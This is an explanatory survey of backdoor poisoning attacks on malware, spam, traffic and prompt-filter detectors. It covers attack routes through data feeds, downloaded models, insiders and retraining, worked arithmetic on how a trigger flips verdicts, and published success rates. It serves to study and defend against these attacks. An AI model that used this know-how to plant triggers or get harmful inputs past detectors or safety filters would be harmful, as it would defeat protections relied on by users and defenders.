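# Backdoored detectors: triggers that make a classifier pass malicious inputs as benign

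## What a malicious-input detector is and what it means to backdoor one

A malicious-input detector is a classifier that labels each input malicious or benign. Antivirus companies use these classifiers to check files, mail providers to check messages, network defenders to check traffic records, and companies that offer language models to check users' prompts. A backdoor in a detector is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the model before it is deployed. The rule makes the detector label an input benign whenever it contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The detector behaves normally on all other inputs, so it appears to its owner to be working, but anyone who knows the trigger can get harmful inputs past it.

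### From labelled examples to a verdict

Antivirus software has long used signatures, which are fixed patterns that match previously analysed threats. A learned detector instead gets its rule from labelled examples. In *EMBER2024*, for example, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) published a large training set and a baseline file scanner. They collected 3,238,315 files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products, and labelled each file using a re-scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it, and as malicious if five or more products with no known ties to one another did. They discarded the rest.

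A program then turned each file into a list of up to 2,568 numbers, its features, which record such things as the file's size and how random its bytes look. From the features and labels of the first 52 weeks' files, a standard learning method built 500 rounds of small decision trees, each round correcting errors that the earlier ones had left. The finished model gives any new file x a score s(x), and a threshold t turns the score into a verdict:

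$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \text{malicious} & \text{if } s(x) \ge t \\ \text{benign} & \text{if } s(x) < t \end{cases}$$

Such a detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a malicious input that it labels benign, and a false positive is a benign input that it labels malicious. Raising t reduces false positives but increases false negatives. With t set to give a false positive rate of 1%, the baseline scanner caught 94.48% of the malware from the final 12 weeks. That test set held 303,000 files of each kind, so the scanner produced about 3,000 false positives and missed about 16,700 malicious files. That many false positives would be unacceptable to many users; Joyce and colleagues note that malware detection often requires a rate below 0.1%. Some detectors also have a middle verdict. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in *Exploiting Machine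 Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, scores each message between 0 and 1 and by default labels those between 0.15 and 0.9 "unsure".

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

A clean detector, meaning one that nobody has tampered with, still misses some malicious inputs. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the antivirus products flagged at first. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to fool a model whose training nobody has tampered with. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

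Some attackers poison a model to ruin it for everybody, which NIST calls an availability attack. Others want to change how it classifies a single input, which is called targeted poisoning. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's message, which rules out an evasion attack, but can send mail that ends up in the filter's training data. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger because the attacker picks the victim input in advance.

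A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger, which makes it attractive to malware authors. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, point out that it takes more effort at the outset than evading a detector one file at a time, but the same trigger can then be used for many different malicious programs. In evasion, the attacker has to search for a flaw the model already has. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, compare the inputs used in evasion to bugs in a model that has not been tampered with. With a backdoor, the attacker installs the flaw and has much more control over what triggers it.

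*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms of trigger for detectors that read tables of numbers. A replacement trigger overwrites certain features with fixed values, while an addition trigger adds a pattern to the existing values.

A backdoor attack is clean-label if every poisoned example keeps its correct label, and corrupted-label if the attacker also changes labels, for instance by marking malicious traffic benign. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has inserted or altered, but papers do not all divide by the same total. The 1% in Severi and colleagues' main experiments means 6,000 files out of a training set of 600,000. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, gives percentages of one class's images, so with ten equal classes its 1.5%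 is only 0.15% of the whole training set.

### The formal statement

Let $F$ be the detector that honest training would have produced and $F_b$ the backdoored one. Let $T$ be the operation that adds the trigger, so that a malicious input $x$ becomes the triggered input $x' = T(x)$. The attacker wants

$$F_b(x) = F(x) \quad \text{for every ordinary input } x,$$

$$F(x') = \text{malicious} \quad \text{but} \quad F_b(x') = \text{benign}.$$

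Severi and colleagues describe the ideal result for malware classifiers this way, in slightly different notation. Real backdoors only come close to it. The condition $F(x') = \text{malicious}$ matters because if the honest detector also passed $x'$, the added pattern would only be a good disguise, and the attack would be evasion.

Attack success rate measures how far the last equation holds. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it for a classifier with any number of classes, as the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class once they carry the trigger. For a detector this becomes

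$$\Pr\left[F_b(T(x)) = \text{benign} \mid x \text{ is malicious}\right].$$

An attack success rate means little without a baseline. At the 1% setting, the *EMBER2024* scanner misses 5.52% of malware that carries no trigger, so an attack success rate of 5% against it would not show that the trigger works. Severi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only malware that the clean model caught. They report the backdoored model's accuracy on those files after adding the trigger, so a low accuracy means a strong attack, and the attack success rate is 100% minus that accuracy.

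### Why routine testing misses the fault

Developers normally judge a detector on a held-out test set, labelled examples they kept out of training. Gu and colleagues model a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if its accuracy on such a set reaches an agreed level. The dishonest trainer never sees the customer's test set, but can still pass this check by making the network behave normally on normal inputs.

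If $F_b$ and $F$ differ only on triggered inputs, and a share $q$ of the test set carries the trigger, their accuracies can differ by at most $q$. In a test set that nobody has seeded with the trigger, $q$ is zero or very close to it. Even if 100 files in the malicious half of the *EMBER2024* test set carried the trigger, and a backdoored scanner passed all of them, its detection rate would drop by about 0.03 percentage points.

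A backdoor can have little effect on a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. Gu and colleagues' backdoored street-sign classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. In Severi and colleagues' attacks on a tree-based malware classifier, accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average. An owner who noticed such a small change would probably attribute it to slightly different training data.

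Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because harmful inputs are often rare. Only about 3% of the traffic records that Høyheim and colleagues used were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 97% of the time. Reporting the false negative rate separately would expose that failure, but it would not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves the rate unchanged on malware without the trigger.

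A test set containing triggered inputs would expose the backdoor, but the owner does not know the trigger, and there are far too many possible patterns to try them all. Availability attacks are much easier to notice. NIST observes that monitoring standard performance measures usually reveals them, because they greatly degrade those measures.

### What is unusual about detectors as targets

Much of the research on backdoors began with image classifiers that have ten or more classes, where the attacker can aim for one particular wrong answer or settle for any wrong answer. A detector has only two classes, so, as Severi and colleagues note, the attacker doesn't have this choice. Someone trying to get a malicious program onto a machine always wants the detector to label it "benign".

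In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example must be correctly labeled. To make the detector associate the trigger with the benign class, the attacker therefore adds the trigger to harmless files, which are labeled benign. The training data need not contain any malware with the trigger, although that is what the attacker wants the detector to pass. A reviewer who opened a poisoned file would find a harmless program with the right label.

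Whether the attacker has to work within this limit depends on who assigns the labels. When antivirus votes determine the labels, as in *EMBER2024*, outsiders can't directly control them, and Severi and colleagues regard clean-label poisoning as practically the only option against malware classifiers. For network traffic, Høyheim and colleagues assume the attacker can change labels, since a victim might download a dataset the attacker has already altered.

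The altered input must also still do its harm. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, but a program may no longer run after arbitrary changes to its bytes. The attacker can change the detector's features, which summarize the input, only by changing the input itself. For example, a network flow record summarizes many packets, so an attacker has to change the packets and accept the resulting record. Severi and colleagues wanted a trigger that they could add to almost any Windows program, and found that they could change only 17 of the classifier's 2,351 features. An attack that requires free choice over every feature may be impossible to carry out with a working program. For the same reason, success rates from image classifiers cannot be assumed to apply to detectors without separate tests.

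### From worm signatures to clean-label backdoors

Poisoning of detectors predates the current generation of neural networks. In 2006 the concern was internet worms, which spread faster than analysts could write signatures for them. A system called Polygraph generated signatures automatically from a pool of suspicious traffic. Its designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the pool was noise, meaning harmless traffic that had landed there by mistake. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, showed that this result was a poor measure of how well Polygraph tolerated deliberate noise. Each copy of their worm also sent harmless decoy traffic designed to confuse the learning step, and 50% noise was then enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures.

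Those decoys worked because Polygraph's first stage misclassified them as worm traffic, so a more careful first stage would have kept them out. Later the same year, *Paragraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, described an attack that this fix would not stop. Every example in the malicious pool was a real, correctly labelled worm, but the worms carried extra features with no function. Polygraph built these features into its signature, and later copies of the worm evaded detection by omitting some of them. By their analysis, a worm that Polygraph could have stopped after it had infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines could reach 33% instead. This was clean-label poisoning before the term was in use. It was also close to a backdoor in reverse, since the attacker evaded detection by omitting a pattern rather than adding one.

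Spam filters came next. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, which works out a raw spam score for each word $w$ from simple counts:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)}$$

Here $r_S(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $r_H(w)$ is the same share for legitimate messages. If the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind and an uncommon word occurs in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, the word's score is 0.09. Adding 100 spam messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.83, although the word is no more typical of real spam than before. Nelson and colleagues used attack messages full of ordinary vocabulary. With 101 of them in a training set of 10,000, the filter marked so much legitimate mail as spam or unsure that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat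 more efficient than it was, because the attack messages were extremely long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

That attack aimed to cause false positives, and every poisoned message was labeled spam. Nelson and colleagues wrote that poisoned messages labeled as legitimate mail might enable stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox.

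None of this work had a trigger in the modern sense. Such triggers arrived in 2017 with *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the network was still 25% less accurate on average when the trigger was present.

The poisoned images in *BadNets* had wrong labels, which made them easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a small classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by how plausible their labels looked. The 300 least plausible included more than 20 of the poisoned images, and their labels were plainly wrong. Two projects in 2018 avoided false labels. Shafahi and colleagues, who named clean-label attacks, retrained only the last layer of an image classifier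 and needed just one poisoned image to make it misclassify a chosen picture. This worked in all 1,099 of their trials and lowered overall accuracy by an average of 0.2%. The attack was much harder when they retrained every layer, succeeding up to 60% of the time with about 50 poisoned images. It was still targeted poisoning, with no trigger.

Turner and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors. They first tried the *BadNets* method with only correctly labelled images, which largely failed. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of ten classes. The attack began to work once they made the poisoned images slightly harder to recognise, so that the trigger was easier to learn than the images' own features.

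## How a trigger gets into a detector and why it flips the verdict

A backdoor attacker needs access to a detector during training, to plant the rule, and after deployment, to send an input that carries the trigger. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. Sending the input is usually easy, since anyone can email a file or type a prompt. Getting access to training is harder, and the known routes differ in what the attacker has to control.

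The taxonomy places backdoors among integrity violations, attacks that make a model give the predictions an attacker wants. It describes attackers by their capabilities, and the most relevant here are control over the training data, the labels, the model's internal numbers (its parameters or weights), the training code, and the inputs that the finished model receives. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a second catalogue, *ATLAS* (2020). It lists techniques for attacking AI systems, grades each one "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", and pairs them with countermeasures.

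### Routes into a detector

Severi and colleagues estimate that training a malware detector takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Benign software is especially hard to cover because it includes programs that companies wrote for their own use, many versions of popular applications, and the output of different compilers. Security companies therefore often rely on files that the public uploads to threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal. To poison this data, an attacker must control the contents of enough harmless programs and get them uploaded, but does not set the labels or decide which companies train on the files. Companies can screen incoming files before training, but Severi and colleagues consider this very laborious because of the volume of files and the specialist staff and tools it takes. Companies can also mix in smaller sets of files they have vetted themselves,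 which dilutes the poisoned data without removing it.

Severi and colleagues modelled five attackers with different knowledge and abilities. The least restricted could tamper with the training data almost freely, but still used only feature values found in real benign files. The others saw only part of the training set, had limited access to the target model, did not know its architecture, or could make only changes that left a program working.

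Downloaded datasets give an attacker more control, because the labels come with the data. The attacker must control the copy that the victim downloads, or something upstream of it. MITRE gives the example of a compromised labelling service. It also describes an exercise on ten popular datasets distributed as lists of web links, where enough of the linked domains had expired and were for sale that a buyer could have replaced part of the content. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A checksum reveals tampering after publication, but not poison that was already in the dataset when the publisher computed it.

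An attacker who supplies the model that a victim downloads controls its weights directly and may never need to touch the victim's data. Severi and colleagues doubt that this route suits malware detection, because security companies are generally risk-averse and prefer to train in-house, or to rent hardware while keeping control of the software. The route looks more plausible for other detectors. MITRE notes that organisations commonly download an open-source model and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller private dataset), and a prompt filter built this way could inherit a backdoor from the original model. Some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues cite a design that persists when the victim retrains the last few layers on clean data. Concern about this supply chain is current. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets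 and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code, although its subject is not detectors.

An attacker can also replace a model after its owner has finished training it. In one exercise that MITRE lists, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private software registries exposed on the internet, containing more than 1,000 different AI models. Outsiders could write to about 70% of the registries. Checksums and digital signatures protect against this kind of substitution. If a model's original supplier is dishonest, MITRE recommends testing for backdoor triggers, but the owner does not know what to test for. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". They suggest that methods for verifying ordinary programs might help, but the randomness in machine learning makes verification harder.

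An insider with permission to change the training data, labels, training code or stored model has the most direct route to planting a trigger, and an outsider with stolen credentials may have the same permissions. In 2020 a misconfigured code repository at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, let an outside researcher register an account and reach production credentials and the keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE includes the case because someone with access to training data could cause misclassifications in the deployed model. The safeguards are access controls on data and models, and records of where each item came from and whether it was altered. Access controls do little against an employee who is supposed to have access, so the owner has to rely on someone else checking the records of that employee's changes.

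An attacker can also get a trigger in through automatic retraining, because owners update their detectors with recently collected inputs to keep up with new threats. The attacker then needs to control only what the system collects and, indirectly, how it labels it. If the system retrains on newly caught attacks, it labels them malicious, so they cannot directly train the detector to treat a trigger as benign. The attacker would have to get triggered files into the benign side of the collection, or exploit the malicious side as the worm writers in *Paragraph* did. (Filters for language models have their own version of this problem, covered with the tests on them.) The benign side can be corrupted in detectors for attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. Vassilev and colleagues describe research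 in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this collection, and the retrained detector later misses real attacks. MITRE advises owners of continually updated models to clean the training data at every update and to watch for drift in the data that might indicate tampering.

For each route, the table gives the closest category in the two catalogues. A grade covers the technique's use against any kind of AI system, so "Realized" does not mean that anyone has used the technique to backdoor a detector.

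| Route | Category in Vassilev and colleagues | Technique in MITRE's catalogue, with grade |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-sourced feed | Clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) | Training Data Poisoning (Realized) |
| Downloaded dataset | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (Realized) |
| Downloaded model | Supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (Realized); Poison AI Model (Demonstrated) |
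| Insider | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) or model poisoning (NISTAML.026) | Training Data Poisoning (Realized); Poison AI Model (Demonstrated) |
| Automatic retraining | Backdoor poisoning, with or without control of labels (NISTAML.023, NISTAML.021) | Training Data Poisoning (Realized) |

### Real cases

There appears to be no public record of a confirmed backdoor in a detector in real use. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented poisoning attacks outside the laboratory, two of them against detectors, but don't describe a trigger in any of them. In all three, the attackers acted after the model was released and relied on its continuous updates.

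The attack closest in purpose to a backdoor targeted Gmail. Around 2016, attackers tried several times to poison its spam filter by sending millions of emails, so that other malicious emails would get through. This would have weakened the filter generally, or for certain kinds of mail, without needing a secret trigger in each email.

In the other case, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time, all with the same compile time and with 74% to 98% of their code in common. According to MITRE, the submitter had used a tool to produce mutated copies of one original, and some copies could not run. The attacker remains unknown, but Vassilev and colleagues say the aim was to get that ransomware family misclassified.

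MITRE grades the technique "Insert Backdoor Trigger" as "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", which suggests that it knows of no criminal use. It does list a superficially similar real incident from 2025, in which model files on the sharing site Hugging Face ran malicious code when a user loaded them. Those files contained ordinary malware. A scanner can look for instructions hidden in a model file, but a backdoor in a detector's weights consists of numbers like all the other weights.

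The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a backdoored detector passes its owner's tests and a triggered file that gets through looks at first like any other false negative.

### How training gives the trigger its weight

A logistic classifier, one of the simplest detectors, is enough to show why the trigger changes the verdict. It adds up the evidence in an input $x$ to get a number called the log-odds, and converts that into a probability $p$ that the input is malicious:

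$$z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $w_j$ is the weight the model has learned for it, and $b$ is a constant. Positive contributions are evidence that the input is malicious and negative ones that it is benign. At $z = 0$ the model assigns equal probability to both.

Suppose a piece of malware has features that add up to log-odds of +4, so the model gives it a 98% probability of being malicious. Now suppose the trigger is a single feature, equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and that poisoning has given it a weight of −6. Adding the trigger brings the log-odds to 4 − 6 = −2 and the probability to 12%. The malicious features are still present and still contribute +4, but the trigger's −6 outweighs them.

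| Input | Log-odds and probability without the trigger | Log-odds and probability with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Typical malware | +4, 98% | −2, 12% |
| Malware with unusually strong evidence | +8, 99.97% | +2, 88% |
| Typical benign file | −4, 1.8% | −10, 0.005% |

Benign files stay benign with or without the trigger, and malware without the trigger keeps its old score because the extra term is zero, so the backdoor is harder to notice. An attack success rate can fall short of 100% because some malware, like the example at +8, carries more evidence than the trigger can cancel. The triggered malware at 12% gets through when the threshold is 50%, but an owner who flagged everything above 10% would catch it and have more false positives.

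The weight of −6 comes from ordinary training. The learning method starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a measure of error $L$, the log loss, on the training set. Write $y_i = 1$ if example $i$ is malicious and $y_i = 0$ if it is benign. For logistic regression, the slope of the error with respect to the trigger's weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\, x_i,$$

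where $x_i$ is 1 if example $i$ contains the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the only examples with the trigger are the poisoned benign files, a set $P$ in which every $y_i$ is 0. The slope reduces to the sum of $p_i$ over $P$, which is always positive. Each training step therefore lowers $w$, and no example pushes it back up.

What eventually stops the fall is a penalty on large weights, which most training procedures include to keep a model from relying too heavily on any one feature. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, the weight settles where

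$$\lambda\,|w| = \sum_{i \in P} p_i .$$

Suppose 1,000 poisoned files each have log-odds of −1 without the trigger, which is a 27% probability of being malicious. If $\lambda$ is 0.15 and all the other weights stay fixed, the balance point for the trigger's weight is almost exactly −6. That weight lowers each file's log-odds to −7 and its probability of being malicious to 0.09%. The 1,000 probabilities then add up to 0.91, which nearly equals the penalty term of 0.15 × 6 = 0.9.

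If the poisoned files are obviously benign, with a score of −4, the same number of them moves the trigger's weight only to about −3.5, because the model already classifies them correctly and has little error left to reduce. Malware that scores +4 without the trigger still has a 61% probability of being malicious with it, so the detector catches it. This fits the image experiments of Turner and colleagues, whose correctly labelled poison worked poorly until they made the images harder to recognise.

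The same arithmetic shows how much the attacker depends on keeping triggered malware out of the training set. Let $M$ be a set of malicious examples that contain the trigger and carry the right label. The balance becomes

$$\lambda\,|w| = \sum_{i \in P} p_i - \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i).$$

Adding 20 such examples, each with evidence of +4, to the 1,000 borderline poisoned files raises the weight from −6 to about −3.7. The model then scores triggered malware at 58%, back above the 50% threshold. So few examples are enough because a badly misjudged example changes the weight much more than one the model already gets right. Retraining on newly caught attacks can therefore also help the owner, provided that some other tool catches the triggered malware and the owner adds it with the correct label. Real models have many other weights that shift at the same time, so the figure of 20 illustrates this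 imbalance, not how many examples a repair would need.

Real detectors are seldom this simple. In a tree-based detector, a feature has no single weight, but its effect is similar. A branch that tests for the trigger leads to a group of training files that are all benign, and the tree lowers the score for everything in that group. Explanation methods such as SHAP, which Severi and colleagues use, divide a model's log-odds for an input into contributions from each feature, with positive ones pointing to malware and negative ones to benign software. A trigger can therefore still outweigh other evidence, although the size of each contribution can vary between files.

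Severi and colleagues also explain the attack geometrically, with each file as a point in a space that has one dimension per feature. Poisoning creates a dense cluster of benign points in the region where the trigger's values lie, and training moves the model's boundary between the classes to fit them. The surrounding clean examples and the features that the attacker cannot change counteract this shift. They argue that the attacker can still succeed if the cluster is dense enough, if few clean examples lie nearby, or if the model already had low confidence in that region.

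A model learns a trigger through normal training, which favors any feature that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to why an input is harmful. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning, and it also happens without attackers. If all the benign files in a training set came from companies that use one installer, a model could learn to classify files with that installer as benign. A poisoner deliberately adds such a shortcut to the training data.

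### The natural-feature argument

Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that defenders cannot, in general, recognise a backdoor by the strength of the learned shortcut or by its lack of connection to malice. As Vassilev and colleagues summarise the result, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data unless the defender makes additional assumptions about the attack.

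The same training set could result from an attack or from ordinary software development. In one case, an attacker adds a pattern to 1,000 harmless programs and uploads them. In the other, a software company's build tool leaves the same pattern in 1,000 of its products, and its customers upload those. If the files are byte-for-byte identical in both cases and antivirus engines label them all benign, the training sets are the same, and the same training procedure produces the same model. A test that examines only the data and the model must then give the same result in both cases, so if it flags the attack, it also raises a false alarm about the company's products.

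A defender therefore has to assume something about how backdoors differ from naturally occurring features. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data, and developed an optimisation method that finds and removes the training examples responsible. It is less clear whether this assumption suits detectors, because benign software is full of strong shared features, since thousands of programs may use the same installer or library. If one of these features were stronger than the trigger, the defence could discard clean files and keep the poisoned ones.

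The argument covers only what one can infer from the data and the model. Outside information can distinguish the two histories. Upload records might show that all 1,000 files came from one new account, or the software company might confirm that the build tool exists. So the records of origin that guard against insiders also help against poisoned feeds.

A detector that learned the build tool's pattern by accident is as bad for its users as a poisoned one. An attacker who noticed the pattern could copy it into malware, and the detector would pass that malware as readily as a poisoned one would.

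### The Cylance case

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding a certain piece of content to malicious files caused Cylance's machine-learning antivirus detector to miss them. The same content worked on many different files, so from the outside it behaved exactly like a trigger.

However, there is no sign that anyone had poisoned the detector. Vassilev and colleagues classify the case as evasion and say it did not lead to attacks in the wild, and MITRE records it as an exercise by researchers. Honest training had probably left the model with a bias towards content of that sort, which the researchers found. Because the honestly trained detector classified the altered file as benign, the case does not meet the condition $F(x') = \text{malicious}$ in the formal definition of a backdoor.

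A poisoned detector needs a different repair from one that learned a weakness from legitimate data. After poisoning, the owner can in principle remove the bad examples and retrain. Cylance's training data contained no planted examples, so retraining on the same data in the same way would probably have produced a similar weakness. The fix has to change what the model learns from legitimate data. The case also shows that a content-based bypass can work on many files without a backdoor. To establish that a backdoor exists, an investigator needs evidence about the model's history, or a clean model trained on data from a trusted source for comparison.

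### Triggers that the attacker did not choose

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) challenged the assumption that only the person who planted a backdoor in an image classifier can use it. They asked whether a third party could also take control of the poisoned model with access to the model and some test images, but not the training data or the original trigger.

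Sun and colleagues reasoned that a triggered image is also an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer, so some of the alterations that fool a poisoned classifier might resemble the trigger. Alterations that fool an ordinary network generally look like meaningless noise, but those that fool a smoothed classifier tend to be visible to people. Sun and colleagues therefore built a smoothed version of the classifier, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, cleans up each copy with a second network, and takes the most common verdict. The alterations that fooled the smoothed versions of poisoned models included patches of colour, mostly related to the colours of the hidden trigger. Such patches were much rarer for a clean model.

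A person then picked out the suspicious areas and made new patches from them. Sun and colleagues report that these patches worked as triggers, with success rates similar to or higher than the original's. They tested models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and models from TrojAI, a dataset of poisoned classifiers. Because a cleverly designed patch can fool almost any image classifier, poisoned or not, they also ran the same procedure on clean classifiers, which it did not break. They concluded that poisoning a classifier opens it to attack by anyone with access to it, and that no backdoor is really secret.

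There is reason to expect some of this to carry over to malware or network detectors, because part of a trigger can be enough to flip the verdict. In the toy example, the trigger lowered the log-odds by 6, but malware at +4 needs a drop of only slightly more than 4 to pass as benign. If the trigger consisted of four features worth −1.5 each, any three would bring the log-odds to −0.5 and the probability of malware to 38%. An outsider could therefore get malware through with most of the pattern, or with another pattern that has a similar effect on the model.

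The experiments do not establish that an outsider could find an alternative trigger in a detector of malicious files or traffic. Sun and colleagues tested only patch triggers, and they say that their method does not apply directly to other forms, such as image warping or reflections. The method also depends on a person noticing something odd in a picture, such as unusual colours, which a table of file features or traffic statistics does not have. They acknowledge that their own expertise may have biased the results, which is partly why they ran a separate study with users. For a detector, an alternative trigger would also have to be something that a working program or a real network connection can contain. The outsider needs the model too, but many detectors run on a company's servers and return only a verdict. An attacker who controls the model can also use cryptography to make the trigger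 hard for others to find, which could limit what inspection of a trained detector can reveal.

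## What tests on malware detectors found

Published backdoor attacks on malware detectors have success rates from about 3% to 100%. The rate depends on the kind of model, whether it reads a table of features or a file's raw bytes, who controls the labels, and how much the attacker knows. It also depends on whether the researchers let the attacker change any feature or only those that can be changed without breaking the file.

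### With a free choice of features

Severi and colleagues attacked two detectors trained on EMBER, an older set of Windows files from the same series as *EMBER2024*. The training set held 300,000 benign and 300,000 malicious files, and a file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines had flagged it. One detector consisted of 100 small decision trees, and the other was a four-layer neural network. Before the attack, the tree-based detector missed 1.7% of malware and raised false alarms on 1.1% of benign files. Both error rates were slightly lower for the neural network.

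The least restricted attacker used 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger covering eight features. The tree-based detector then recognised only 2.8% of the triggered malware, an attack success rate of about 97%. Accuracy on clean files barely changed, and the false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a quarter as many poisoned files, the success rate was still 69%. Larger triggers worked better. At 1% poisoning, the success rate was 60% with four features and almost 100% with sixteen.

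The neural network was harder to attack. The same kind of trigger needed 128 features to reach a 98% success rate, and reached 63% with 16 features. Adding more poison did not always help. When the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the success rate of the 16-feature trigger against the network fell from 79% to 46%, while another kind of trigger stayed at about 89% throughout.

A trigger designed using the neural network also worked on the tree-based detector, where it cut accuracy on triggered malware by about 82%, so the attacker did not need the victim's own model. An attacker with only a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it.

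### With only the features a real file allows

The attack became much weaker when Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to the 17 features they could edit in real programs, although they describe the decrease as slight. In the runs they later used to test defences, 17% to 44% of triggered malware got past the tree-based detector at 1% poisoning, depending on the trigger. The weakest trigger was also the hardest for their data filters to find.

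An attacker who could only send queries to the detector did better, reaching 55% at the same 1% poisoning rate. Doubling the rate to 2% brought results close to those with a free choice of features. An attacker limited to editable features, a different model and a fifth of the data did much worse, cutting accuracy on triggered malware by about 11% at 1% poisoning and about 40% at 4%.

These figures come from altered feature tables. To find out whether altered files still worked, Severi and colleagues tried to add a trigger to each of 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors what a program does. They repeated this with a second trigger. Some programs could not take the trigger. Of those that could, 61% (47 programs) still behaved maliciously with one trigger and 66% (44 programs) with the other. The sandbox had recognised only 93 of the original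 100 as malicious before any alteration, so the triggers did not cause the whole loss.

If malware had a 44% chance of passing the detector and, independently, a 47% chance of surviving the alteration, roughly a fifth of randomly chosen malicious programs would do both. Severi and colleagues point out that an attacker who writes new malware can improve these odds by designing it to fit the trigger. The poisoned files were less of a problem for the attacker. Every benign program that accepted the trigger still looked benign in the sandbox, and two commercial antivirus products did not change their verdicts.

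Severi and colleagues also attacked detectors for other file types, using only changes meant to preserve behaviour. On 10,000 PDF files, the attack success rate averaged 79% at 1.5% poisoning, although results varied widely at lower poisoning rates. On about 129,000 Android apps, attacks on a linear classifier averaged 57% success at 2% poisoning.

### Thirty files instead of six thousand

A later attack needed far less poisoned data. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) poisoned 30 of EMBER's 300,000 benign training files (0.01%). The neural network they trained on this data detected less than 0.3% of malware carrying the trigger, and in one experiment a single poisoned file was enough. The attack was almost as effective when they used only 16 editable features and took the poisoned files from outside the victim's original training set.

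Tian and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. Many malware features can take a huge range of values, and large parts of that range contain few training files. A few poisoned files can determine what a model learns there because almost no clean files counteract them. Tian and colleagues also found that adding many badly chosen poisoned files could weaken an attack, which may help explain why extra poison sometimes hurt Severi and colleagues' attack on the neural network. The poisoning rate is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a contaminated dataset is.

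The attack transferred poorly from the neural network to a tree-based detector, even with 6,000 poisoned files. Tian and colleagues think this is because trees, unlike other models, divide the data with if-then rules. But Severi and colleagues had found the tree-based detector easier to backdoor than the network, so neither type is safer in general.

Altered files also kept working more often than in the earlier tests. A sandbox judged 81 of 100 altered Windows malware files malicious, compared with 89 before alteration, and all 200 Android apps that Tian and colleagues altered still ran. Of the eight existing defences they tried, five did not work. The other three helped only on some data or had serious drawbacks. For example, adding noise during training stopped the attack on EMBER but reduced the detector's accuracy on clean files to 86%.

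### A backdoor for one author's malware

The attacks described so far let through any malware that carries the trigger, but a malware author has little reason to protect competitors. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2023), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, tested a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware. The trigger works in combination with characteristics that one malware family shares, so adding it to another family should not change the detector's verdict.

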